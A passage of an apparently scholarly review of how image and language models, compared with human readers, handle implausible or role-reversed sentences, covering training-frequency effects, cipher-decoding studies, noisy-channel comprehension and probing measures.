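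A low rating also doesn't mean an override occurred. When Lovering and Pavlick looked at six failed pictures of rare relations, five were missing either the subject or the object. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) reports similar failures by Stable Diffusion XL on "a mouse chasing a cat": 12 had missing objects, 7 had the wrong direction, 3 had no interaction and only 2 had reversed roles.

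Lovering and Pavlick ran one check that comes closer to measuring overrides. They showed raters the picture for "a ball chasing a dog" and asked how well it matched "a dog chasing a ball". If the familiar scene overrides the sentence, the match should improve as dogs chasing balls become more common in the captions. The weight on that frequency was only +0.04, with a p-value of 0.53, which doesn't support the usual claim that familiar scenes override the sentence. They thought the check as a whole largely agreed with their predictions, though it added little to the main experiment.

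### The usual roles of words

For relations that never appeared in training, the usual roles of the words were a better predictor. Pictures were worse by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the requested agent appeared elsewhere as an object. Lovering and Pavlick concluded that the model draws a ball chasing a dog badly because balls are usually the object of an action, rather than because dogs often chase balls.

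The evidence for this is mixed. If usual roles were the main cause, a word that is usually an agent should also be hard to draw as a patient, so the weight on Oxx should be negative. But for unseen relations it was +0.10 and statistically significant. In addition, words that seldom appear as agents often name things that cannot act. It isn't obvious what a photograph of a ball chasing a dog should look like, so a human illustrator might get low ratings for it too.

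The mouse example avoids this problem because mice can chase things. The image models that Malakouti and Kovashka tested could draw a mouse chasing a boy but not a mouse chasing a cat, so the mouse's usual role cannot explain the failure. The familiar scene of a cat chasing a mouse probably matters, unless the models are much less likely to draw a cat than a boy as the target of an action. The two studies are compatible, since Malakouti and Kovashka picked pairs with a strong usual direction, while many of Lovering and Pavlick's triads probably had no well-known scene that conflicted with them. An event prior could be strong for a few famous pairs but barely affect an average over hundreds.

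### The horse and the astronaut again

The abstract of Lovering and Pavlick's paper simplifies their results by stating that if "astronaut riding horse" is frequent in the training data, pictures for "horse riding astronaut" will tend to be poor. This agrees with the regression on all the triads together, where the weight on the reverse count was −0.20. But that figure combines requests for the more common order, where the effect was strong, with requests for the less common order, such as "horse riding astronaut", where it was weak or absent.

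The body of the paper is more careful. It reports no strong evidence that the request for a horse riding an astronaut fails *because* astronauts riding horses are common. Lovering's later web page about the study repeats the simple account near the top and this conclusion at the end. Only the conclusion fits the numbers. Stable Diffusion 2.1 did draw an astronaut on a horse when asked for the reverse, but a regression over hundreds of triads cannot establish why one prompt failed.

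The web page also describes xxS differently, as how often the *object* word appears as a subject. By that description, the weight of −0.19 would apply to the dog in "a ball chasing a dog", not the ball. The definitions above follow the paper. Lovering adds on the page that reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on its own output, has apparently helped image models with such requests since 2023, but he expects the same problems to persist in a milder form.

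### Changing the training data

Frequent scenes differ from rare ones in many ways besides frequency. They may be easier to photograph or recognise, and some rare scenes may be rare because they are impossible. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they assume the counts are the cause. To test the assumption, researchers have to change the training data and see what happens.

For *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Chang, Zhang and colleagues trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions specifying which was on top. They controlled two properties of the training set, completeness and balance. Completeness is the share of icons that appear at least once in a given position. Balance is how evenly each icon's appearances are split between the two positions, measured by entropy on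 a scale from 0 to 1. An icon that is on top in nine out of ten of its pictures has a balance of about 0.47.

They then tested the models on arrangements missing from the training set. If some icons had never appeared in one of the positions, the models never reached full accuracy, and with smaller sets of icons they stayed below 50%. The models got all the new arrangements right when every icon had appeared equally often in both positions. The proportion of possible arrangements in the training set was a poor predictor of success. Skewing the order of the icons in the captions, while keeping their positions in the pictures balanced, mostly just slowed learning.

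This is good evidence that skewed roles can cause errors, since Chang and colleagues created the skew themselves. But "on top" is a much simpler role than "chaser", and these models were trained only on icons. In a full-sized model, balancing the roles fixed only some errors. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* gave Stable Diffusion XL extra training on a balanced set of mice chasing cats and cats chasing mice. Missing objects in its pictures of a mouse chasing a cat fell from 12 to 4, but reversed roles rose from 2 to 6. The model got better at including both animals but did not reliably learn which one should chase.

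Training frequency also matters for CLIP, which provides DALL-E 2's text encoder. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that how often individual objects appear in training predicts how well CLIP handles combinations of objects it has never seen together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP and larger models built on it are highly sensitive to how often two concepts occur together. Both studies concern which things appear in a picture, so they don't show whether frequency has the same effect when a model must work out who is doing what to whom.

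### Predicting the errors of text models

Researchers can run a more controlled test on text models by choosing a task with exactly one right answer and varying how ordinary that answer is as text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. The 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, covers five models and eleven tasks.

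The researchers predicted where the models would fail by considering how they were trained. A model trained to predict Internet text should do better when the right answer is likely text (output probability) and when the task is common on the Internet (task probability). The likelihood of the question's text (input probability) should also matter, but less often.

One of their tasks was a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "changed" becomes "punatrq" and "chanted" becomes "punagrq". Decoding is mechanical, so the likelihood of the message shouldn't matter. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the calculation behind the biting example, to explain why it might matter anyway. The probability of an answer depends both on how well it fits the coded letters and on how likely it is as text, which is called its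 prior. For a perfect decoder, no wrong answer fits the letters, so the prior has no influence. A language model always gives wrong readings of the letters some probability, so the prior can change its answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the coded word is "punagrq" and that the model's reading of the letters favours "chanted", the correct answer, over "changed" by 99 to 1. In a sentence about names and security reasons, "changed" might be a thousand times as likely as "chanted". The model would then favour "changed" by about ten to one.

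GPT-4 made this mistake when decoding a message that said people's names "were chanted for security reasons". It answered that they were changed. McCoy and colleagues made a set of such messages by replacing one word in each of several ordinary sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct, altered one. These errors closely resemble overrides, because the models gave familiar text instead of what the message said.

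The table gives some of GPT-4's accuracies.

| Task | What varied | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | Output | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

A likely message in the cipher test was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The least likely messages were scrambled, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Scrambled sentences are also ungrammatical, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an unusual meaning. The messages with one replaced word isolate that effect better because they stayed grammatical.

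Task probability had an even larger effect on ciphers. People often use rot-13, a shift of 13, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers in online forums. It is over a hundred times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common, because people use them to explain ciphers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and less than 3% with any other shift.

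The three shifts that GPT-4 managed, 1, 3 and 13, are all ones that people use. Other explanations fit less well. If small shifts were easier, GPT-4 should also have managed a shift of 2. Encoding and decoding are the same operation for rot-13, since two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started, but that doesn't explain the success at 1 and 3. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method, though its accuracy was still noticeably higher at 13.

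McCoy and colleagues claimed that the rare tasks are harder for language models, not that the models cannot do them. When they asked GPT-4 to work step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better on common shifts and likely messages.

### Reasoning models and later tests

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% on the most likely messages and 47% on the least likely. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was slightly larger, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

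Task probability seemed to have little effect on o1 until McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. For instance, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. When both scores are nearly perfect, they can't show which version is harder for the model. In the harder tests, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words began with "i". It was also better at rot-13 than at a shift of 12 when the messages were less likely.

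They also found that o1 used far more tokens to work out second-letter acronyms than first-letter ones, despite the nearly identical accuracy. Rarity can therefore make a model use more tokens even when it barely affects accuracy.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied step-by-step answers in more detail. Shift ciphers suit this because shifts that take more steps aren't always rarer. Rot-13, for example, takes many steps but is common. They found that probability, memorisation and a genuine but error-prone form of reasoning all affected the answers.

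The evidence on newer models is patchy. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, with a shift of 12, GPT-4o decoded 36% of messages exactly on one set of texts, 11% on another and none on a third. Accuracy therefore still depended on the text for a model newer than GPT-4. In an informal test in April 2026, Invent with Python (2026) sent chat models a rot-13 message asking them to call the writer Christopher, and models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did so. But the test used the most common cipher and a very ordinary message, so success is weak evidence about the hard cases.

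Counting tasks have a similar history. GPT-4 tended to be more accurate when the right answer was a multiple of ten, and in one example it counted 29 letters as 30. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that models' accuracy at counting the items in a list depended on the kind of item, even after controlling for tokenization. But reasoning removes many simple counting errors. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six recent models counted letters with 80.3% accuracy without reasoning and 99.3% with a high level of reasoning. On one item, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 to all 100.

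The original accuracies therefore no longer describe what leading models can do. It is less clear whether the differences between them have disappeared. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of cipher tests on the leading models of 2026 with tasks hard enough to keep scores well below 100%, while also counting the tokens used.

### From correlation to mechanism

McCoy and colleagues changed the message while keeping the cipher the same, so their experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. Something about ordinary messages makes them easier to decode, but accuracy alone doesn't show what happens inside the model. For o1, McCoy and colleagues suggested that likely text could have an advantage each time the model produces a token, or that the model could be more likely to follow lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

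One approach is to measure the prior separately. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any answer, so a model without preferences would have spread its probability evenly over the 26 options, but all three had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift, perhaps because Caesar's own cipher used a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. This confirms that the models have priors about ciphers, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether those priors predict mistakes on real messages.

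Evidence from inside a model can point to a different cause. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested models on counting repeated words. In Llama 3.2, the researchers could read the correct count from the model's internal numbers at the same layer where the wrong answer formed. They traced the error to one block of the network, which produced the same wrong answer however long the list was. Someone who saw only the answers might have blamed a preference for common numbers, as with GPT-4's 30. Similarly, we can use Lovering and Pavlick's ratings to predict which picture requests are likely to fail, but not to determine whether the model lost track of the roles or represented them correctly and drew something else.

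## How people and models answer questions about implausible sentences

A yes-or-no question leaves fewer ways to go wrong than a picture does. In the tests of Stable Diffusion XL, for example, the mouse or the cat was often missing. With a question, anyone who reads "the cocktail blended the bartender" and agrees that the bartender blended the cocktail has given an answer that the sentence doesn't support. Psychologists were asking people questions like this long before language models could answer them, and people often make this mistake too. A model's errors are therefore hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same kind of sentence.

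### Misread passives

In 2003, the psychologist Fernanda Ferreira reported that people misread implausible passives such as "the dog was bitten by the man". According to Bader and Meng's *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025), participants in such experiments often make mistakes when they name the agent or patient of a sentence they have just read.

*What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) describes Ferreira's explanation that readers use two shortcuts, both of which fail on this sentence: they take the first noun as the agent, and they favour events that fit what they know about the world.

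According to the good-enough account of reading, people analyse a sentence only as closely as their purpose requires, which saves effort and usually works. The account predicts more misreading when a task strains memory and less when people have a reason to read closely, as in proofreading.

Bader and Meng explain the passive errors differently. They argue that readers can understand the sentence correctly and then make a mistake when working out which noun to name. The evidence is that the errors depend on the task. When they gave people implausible German passives followed by yes-or-no questions, few answers contradicted the sentence, and earlier experiments in English had found the same.

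### Guessing what somebody meant

Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi ran those English experiments and published them in 2013. They proposed that people who answer against the words are often making a sensible guess about what the writer intended. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia* lists some of the things that can corrupt a message on the way, including speech errors, background conversation in a café and wandering attention. A sensible reader allows for this "noise". The noisy-channel account expresses the idea with Bayes' rule:

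P(intended | heard) ∝ P(intended) × P(heard | intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(intended) is the prior, which reflects how plausible a meaning is and how common its grammatical construction is. P(heard | intended) is the chance that someone who intended one sentence would produce, or be heard to produce, the other.

Gibson and colleagues used sentences about giving. In "the mother gave the candle the daughter", the candle receives the daughter, just as the boy receives the ball in "the mother gave the boy the ball". The candle is also the recipient in "the mother gave the daughter to the candle". Adding "to" before "the daughter" would make the first candle sentence ordinary, and removing "to" would do the same for the second.

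Suppose, with invented figures, that the ordinary meaning is 1,000 times as likely beforehand as the strange one, and that a writer who means the strange event nearly always words it correctly. Suppose too that writers drop a "to" with probability 0.01, insert a stray one with probability 0.0001, and swap two nouns with probability 0.00001. The calculation for each sentence is then:

| Sentence | Slip needed for the ordinary meaning | Prior odds × chance of the slip | Result |
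|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | A missing "to" | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 | 10 to 1 for the ordinary meaning |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | An extra "to" | 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 | 10 to 1 for the literal reading |
| The horse rode the astronaut | Two swapped nouns | 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01 | 100 to 1 for the literal reading |

Gibson and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about who or what received something. According to Bader and Meng, people answered correctly about 50% of the time when "to" was missing, about 60% when it was extra, and nearly 100% for the ordinary versions.

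The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the invented example. The odds of the ordinary reading are 1 to 1 at 50% accuracy and about 0.67 to 1 at 60%. The first odds are only 1.5 times the second, compared with 100 times in the table. According to the account, each reader also adopts the most probable meaning, so identical readers would all give the same answer to the same sentence. Rates near 50% therefore suggest that the most probable meaning differs between people or between sentences.

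Further support comes from sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine to most people at first but has no sensible literal reading, because it compares a number of people with nothing. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, analysed ratings of such sentences from 494 people. They used both language models and human answers to estimate the probability of the meanings a speaker might have had in mind, and these estimates helped predict how acceptable each sentence seemed. The estimates also accounted for why the illusion is stronger with "than I have" than with "than the teacher has", a difference that had puzzled earlier researchers.

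Zhang and colleagues also point out that the noisy-channel and good-enough accounts can both be true. The noisy-channel formula describes which interpretation a reader should reach, while the good-enough account describes how a reader with limited time and attention reaches one. An answer that agrees with the formula therefore doesn't show that the reader calculated it.

### What readers make of swapped nouns

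To read "the horse rode the astronaut" as an ordinary sentence, a reader has to assume that the writer swapped the two nouns. Gibson and colleagues found that people rarely make this kind of correction. When told that a ball kicked a girl, participants nearly always answered that the ball did the kicking. Gibson and colleagues concluded that readers consider whether a sentence has one missing or extra word, but not more drastic errors.

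Bader and Meng describe a later study by Poppels and Levy that complicated that conclusion. It used sentences about a package falling from the floor to the table. People's answers contradicted the literal meaning more often than with simple actives and passives, but less often than with the sentences about giving. Readers were apparently willing to assume that the writer had swapped two words, which could have been "from" and "to" or "floor" and "table".

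German makes it possible to tell these apart because *der* marks a masculine subject and *den* a masculine object. "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" puts the object first and means that the bone ate the dachshund. Swapping *den* and *der* makes it mean that the dachshund ate the bone, in the usual subject-first order. "Der Knochen hat den Dackel gegessen" also means that the bone ate the dachshund, but it puts the subject first. Swapping its articles also produces the sensible meaning, but in the much rarer object-first order. In the collection of German sentences that Bader and Meng consulted, the subject comes first about 6.8 times as often as the object.

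If readers were correcting swapped nouns, they should misread subject-first and object-first sentences equally often, since swapping nouns doesn't change whether the subject or the object comes first. But Bader and Meng found that answers often contradicted object-first sentences and rarely contradicted subject-first ones. They concluded that people answering questions consider that the articles may have been swapped, if that gives a more common sentence type, but not that the nouns may have been. So people should nearly always take "the horse rode the astronaut" as written.

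Answers still depend on the task. In Bader and Meng's last experiment, participants were asked to correct implausible sentences, so they knew something was wrong with them, and they often swapped the nouns. Answers that contradicted a sentence's wording also became more common when fewer of the sentences in an experiment were implausible. Bader and Meng suggest that readers adjust their prior expectation of how likely an implausible sentence is. Someone who has just read 20 sentences about bones eating dogs has reason to expect another.

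Whether an override is reasonable depends partly on how likely the sentence is to contain a mistake. In an ordinary message, "she gave the candle the daughter" is probably missing a "to", and a helpful assistant would answer as if the word were there. In a test full of strange sentences, the same answer is a poor guess. Overriding "a horse riding an astronaut" is even harder to justify, because a writer is unlikely to produce that phrase by accident.

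### ChatGPT in December 2022

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT (the 15 December 2022 version) and Vicuna, a smaller open model, on the sentences about giving. They used 20 sets of sentences and presented each item 1,000 times. The table shows how often each model answered according to the plausible meaning instead of what the sentence said, alongside the approximate human rates from 2013.

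| Sentence type | People | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 50% | 92% | 54% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 40% | 56% | 47% |

ChatGPT showed the same pattern as people, but more strongly. It misread only 3% of plausible sentences, so it could handle the constructions, and its errors on the implausible ones were overrides. The odds of an override were about nine times as high with a missing "to" as with an extra one, compared with 1.5 times for people. This comparison is rough because Cai and colleagues changed some of the materials. To check whether ChatGPT might have learned the result from published papers, they removed the examples those papers mention and found the same pattern.

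Vicuna's similar numbers have a different explanation. It also misread 37% of the plausible sentences, which suggests that it often couldn't tell who received what. The difference between its scores on plausible and implausible sentences was not statistically significant.

Cai and colleagues give the example question "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" The correct answer is yes for the plausible sentences and no for the implausible ones, so a model that tended to answer yes would appear to favour plausible meanings. If all the questions were like this, part of ChatGPT's 92% may come from that tendency. But the tendency would affect both constructions equally, so it cannot explain why the missing "to" caused so many more errors.

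Another of their experiments used trivia questions with a false detail, such as one that calls Snoopy, a dog, a black and white cat and asks which comic strip he appears in. The instructions were to answer the question, or to reply "wrong" if it contained an error. ChatGPT reported the error only 13% of the time when the question said "cat" and 17% when it said "mouse". Many people also miss errors like this. A familiar question again seems to have overridden the actual wording, though no grammatical error was involved.

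### Hunting the deer

Plausibility and difficult grammar often occur together, so either may cause an error. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) separated the two with garden-path sentences, whose beginnings invite a wrong reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers tend to take "the deer" as what the man hunted, then have to revise when they reach "ran," which needs a subject.

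Amouyal and colleagues varied grammar and plausibility separately in sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods," where "the deer" can be misread as the object of "hunted." Reordering the sentence as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" removes the ambiguity. Replacing "deer" with "child" keeps the ambiguity but makes the misreading implausible. They then asked whether the man hunted the deer, or the child.

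The human participants saw the sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. Each saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn to expect the trap. They answered 95.4% of the simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but only 37.0% of the questions about hunting. Plausibility affected the answers more than grammar did. For the plausible sentences, removing the trap made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.065).

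Like people, many of the models made more errors when the grammar was misleading and when the wrong analysis was plausible. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best average accuracy, at 78%, followed by Google's Gemma 2 27B at 74%. Asking models to reason step by step did not change the results significantly.

But many of these errors aren't overrides. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as correct, though they acknowledged that the accurate answer is "not necessarily". A man who is out hunting when a deer runs past may well be hunting that deer, so answering "yes" goes beyond the sentence without contradicting it. Answering that the boy washed the dog is more clearly an error for "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", which means that the boy washed himself.

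Paraphrases are more informative than yes-or-no answers. When Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods", almost all the models got more than 90% right for the versions that were not garden-path sentences. So they generally did not treat the deer as the grammatical object of "hunted", and a "yes" to the question was probably an inference about the scene. Every model paraphrased the garden-path versions less accurately, which suggests real misreadings. DALL-E 3 made a similar mistake. Given the garden-path sentence about the boy, it drew him washing the dog, but it drew the scene correctly when the clauses were swapped.

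### A larger test of implausible sentences

Asami and Sugawara built a dataset called GELP (good-enough language processing), which covers eight constructions. They had GPT-3.5 write ordinary sentences such as "The boy kicked the ball", then swapped the nouns to make implausible ones. To add memory load, they put some sentences alongside one or two unrelated ones. The dataset has 7,680 items, half of them implausible.

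The human participants were 304 native English speakers, who read each sentence and answered a question about it after it had disappeared. They were right on 87.9% of plausible items and 85.4% of implausible ones, so implausibility had little effect. Memory demands had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 92.8% for a single sentence to 80.9% when there were two others. Accuracy was also much lower when the right answer was no (76.5%) than when it was yes (96.7%).

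Asami and Sugawara suggest that people read everything superficially because the task was demanding. The large share of implausible sentences may also help explain the small difference, because Bader and Meng found fewer misreadings when many of the sentences were implausible. The scoring also hides some individual errors, because each item's "human answer" was the majority of three responses. If people independently misread a kind of sentence 25% of the time, the majority would be wrong only about 16% of the time.

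Asami and Sugawara trained versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that is small by current standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the second sentence reversed the nouns, the 12-layer version rejected it 83.3% of the time for active sentences with two participants, 43.5% for passives and only 7.0% for constructions with three participants. People rejected it 85.6% of the time for passives and 66.0% for three-participant constructions.

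These figures combine plausible and implausible sentences, so they do not show a preference for plausible events. A better explanation is that BERT accepted almost any sentence made of the same words. Adding 800 similar passives and three-participant sentences to its training data raised its agreement with the human answers from 74.3% to 84.3%, so a lack of suitable examples caused at least part of the original problem.

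### Reading while doing arithmetic

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) used part of GELP to test seven later models. People rely more on plausibility when they are also doing another task, so the study tried giving the models a second task too. It placed arithmetic between the words of a sentence, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". In one condition, the model had to solve the sums before answering a question about the sentence. In a second, it saw the same text but ignored the sums, and in a third, it saw the sentence alone.

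In four of the six constructions that remained in the analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy on implausible sentences fell when it had to add up numbers. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed a similar pattern, but their drops were tiny and their accuracy stayed around 100%. The other four models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, generally did worse when numbers appeared in the text, whether or not they had to add them up.

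The near-perfect scores come from a selected set of models and questions. When implausible sentences were presented alone, Emura and Sugawara excluded any model that scored below 70% overall, which ruled out GPT-3.5, and any construction on which a model scored below 80%. For all seven remaining models, the second rule removed sentences like "The boy gave the apple the girl", the type that caused the most overrides in the 2013 experiment and in ChatGPT. It also removed "The cook made the bread the man", which has the same structure. The exclusions make sense for a study of the effect of adding arithmetic, but the scores don't cover the construction most likely to cause an override.

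The errors that appeared only with arithmetic were most common in sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift" and "The uncle bought the nephew for the toy". GPT-4o also often failed on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". Emura and Sugawara noticed that all of these sentences look sensible without their small words, as in "chef send friend gift" and "bartender blend cocktail". They concluded that the models were relying on the order of the main words and on world knowledge.

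The noisy-channel account offers another explanation for the first two types, because removing "to" or "for" makes each sentence ordinary. Passives help distinguish the two explanations because they need larger changes. To make "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" ordinary, a reader would have to swap the nouns or remove both "was" and "by", and readers who allow only for small slips should seldom do either. GPT-4o's errors on passives therefore look more like Ferreira's shortcuts than sensible corrections. Both explanations remain possible for o3-mini and o4-mini, whose few errors were mostly on the first two types.

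Some errors may also come from a general tendency to say yes, since the new errors were more frequent when the correct answer was no. But models also wrongly answered no when asked whether the cocktail had blended the bartender. A tendency to say yes can't explain that mistake, so these wrong "no" answers are better evidence of overrides than the wrong "yes" answers.

It is less certain that the arithmetic used up some limited resource in the models, as Emura and Sugawara propose. The condition in which models ignored the sums controls for the clutter in the text, but the tasks differed in other ways. When models had to do the sums, they were instructed to give priority to the arithmetic and to write out their sums before answering the question, which put more text between the sentence and the answer. The prompt also included an example in which a refrigerator painted a carpenter and the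 correct answer was yes. A reader who took that example seriously would have little reason to assume that later odd sentences were mistakes.

Emura and Sugawara ran the same design on people, with only single-digit sums. They recruited 33 native speakers and kept the data of the 14 who met the criteria. The average accuracies were:

| | Sentence alone | Sums present but ignored | Sums solved |
|---|---|---|---|
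| Plausible | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Implausible | 92% | 84% | 75% |

In the unrounded scores, the gap between plausible and implausible sentences grew from 2.5 points to 6.4 when people also had to solve sums. Most of the drop in scores was common to both kinds of sentence, since scores on plausible sentences also fell by 13 points. There were 14 people with 65 trials each, so if the trials were spread evenly, each figure in the table is based on at most about 150 answers, and chance could easily account for the wider gap. Emura and Sugawara considered the sample too small for a statistical test.

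On the remaining constructions, o3-mini and o4-mini were more accurate than people. The newest of the seven models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. Distinguishing between the leading models of 2026 would require a harder test, preferably one that keeps "gave the candle the daughter".

### When plausibility should decide

An override happens when a prior counts for too much, but in an ambiguous sentence a prior can also count for too little. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested this in Turkish with sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong." Turkish grammar allows either the bodyguard or the model to have run away, though the model is more likely given world knowledge.

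Karakaş wrote 40 such sentences, half favouring the first reading and half the second, and had other people rate their plausibility. The 86 Turkish speakers in the main experiment chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 65.2% of the time when plausibility favoured it and 26.3% when plausibility favoured the other noun, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. The shift was 0 points for a Turkish version of GPT-2 and 10 for a small Turkish model based on DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen3 30B, it was 20 points in the wrong direction.

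Karakaş concludes that plausibility guides these models less reliably than it guides people. The human result is strong, but the model results rest on very few sentences. The 10-point shift comes from two sentences out of 20, and Qwen3's reversal comes from two out of 10. None of the three shifts in the models' choices was statistically significant. A finer measure of Qwen3's preferences did show a significant effect in the wrong direction, but it also used only 20 sentences. Karakaş also compared the probabilities that the models gave to two continuations, whereas people answered a question. The study did not include the strongest Turkish-capable models.

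Cai and colleagues found a related weakness in the ChatGPT of early 2023. They used sentences such as "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", in which either man could have the rifle. If an earlier sentence mentions two poachers, people are more likely to read "with a rifle" as identifying which poacher the hunter killed. ChatGPT interpreted the poacher as having the rifle 6% of the time, whether there was one poacher or two. The word "dangerous" may already have been enough to identify him, but when Cai and colleagues left that word out, Vicuna also showed almost no difference between the one-poacher and two-poacher versions.

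These results are compatible with the evidence that familiar patterns can override what a sentence says. A model can strongly associate bartenders with blending cocktails and still fail to judge which of two people is more likely to run from reporters. The association needs only a common link between words, but the judgment requires the model to compare two possible events and connect the comparison to the grammar. If this explanation is right, the same model could rely on plausibility when a sentence has only one reading and neglect it when a sentence is ambiguous. Testing this would require giving the same models both kinds of sentence, in the same language and with the same kind of question.

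## What sentence probabilities and internal states show about roles

A model that denies that the cocktail blended the bartender may have lost track of the roles, had them right but given the familiar answer anyway, or misunderstood the question. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the last possibility as a reason to examine internal states instead of asking questions, since a model could represent the roles in a sentence without knowing what the word "agent" means. They add that a correct answer isn't reliable evidence that a model has the roles right, because a shallow shortcut can produce the same answer.

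The simplest alternative is the sentence's log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each token, given the ones before it. Surprisal applies the same idea to one word. It equals −log₂ P(word | earlier words), so a word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits.

Other measures use hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token at each layer. Two hidden states have a high cosine similarity if they point in nearly the same direction. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a word is the agent or the patient. Attention weights set how much each token's vector draws on the vectors of other tokens.

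| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | Which of two sentences the model expects more | How it would interpret the less expected one |
| Surprisal at a word | Whether the earlier words make this word more or less likely | Which feature of the earlier words matters |
| Cosine similarity | Whether two states are alike overall | Whether a small part of the state carries the roles |
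| Probe | Whether the state contains the information | Whether the model uses it |
| Attention weights | Which words feed into which | What the model takes from them |

### Impossible and unlikely events

People seldom write "The laptop bought the teacher", so a model that predicts text well must give it a low probability. That low probability doesn't show that the model misread the sentence. If it is lower than the probability of "The teacher bought the laptop", it is mild evidence that the model uses word order, because a model that ignored order would score both sentences the same. The familiar pattern overrides the sentence only if the model then continues as if the teacher had bought the laptop.

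Probabilities near zero can still carry information. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 phrases with several endings each, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an airfryer, a freezer or a sigh. People rated the freezer and the sigh about equally unlikely, at the bottom of the scale. Probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models separated impossible endings, such as the freezer, from inconceivable ones, such as the sigh.

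Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, compared ordinary sentences with their reversals. Their later version covers five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), which has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one group of pairs, most reversals described something impossible, as with the laptop. In another, the reversals were only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny" instead of "The nanny tutored the boy". A model scored a point each time it gave the ordinary sentence the higher probability, and people scored a point when their average plausibility rating was higher for that sentence.

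| | Possible or impossible (128 pairs) | Likely or unlikely (129 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |

Kauf and colleagues dropped participants who didn't rate the possible events clearly above the impossible ones, which partly explains the perfect human score. But the models' scores drop much more between the two columns than the human scores do.

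One explanation is that the first column only requires a model to expect a living thing before "bought". Kauf and colleagues checked this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which all have a living subject and a non-living object. The models averaged 89% and people 99%, so unlikely events remained harder to recognise even when both sentences in a pair followed this pattern.

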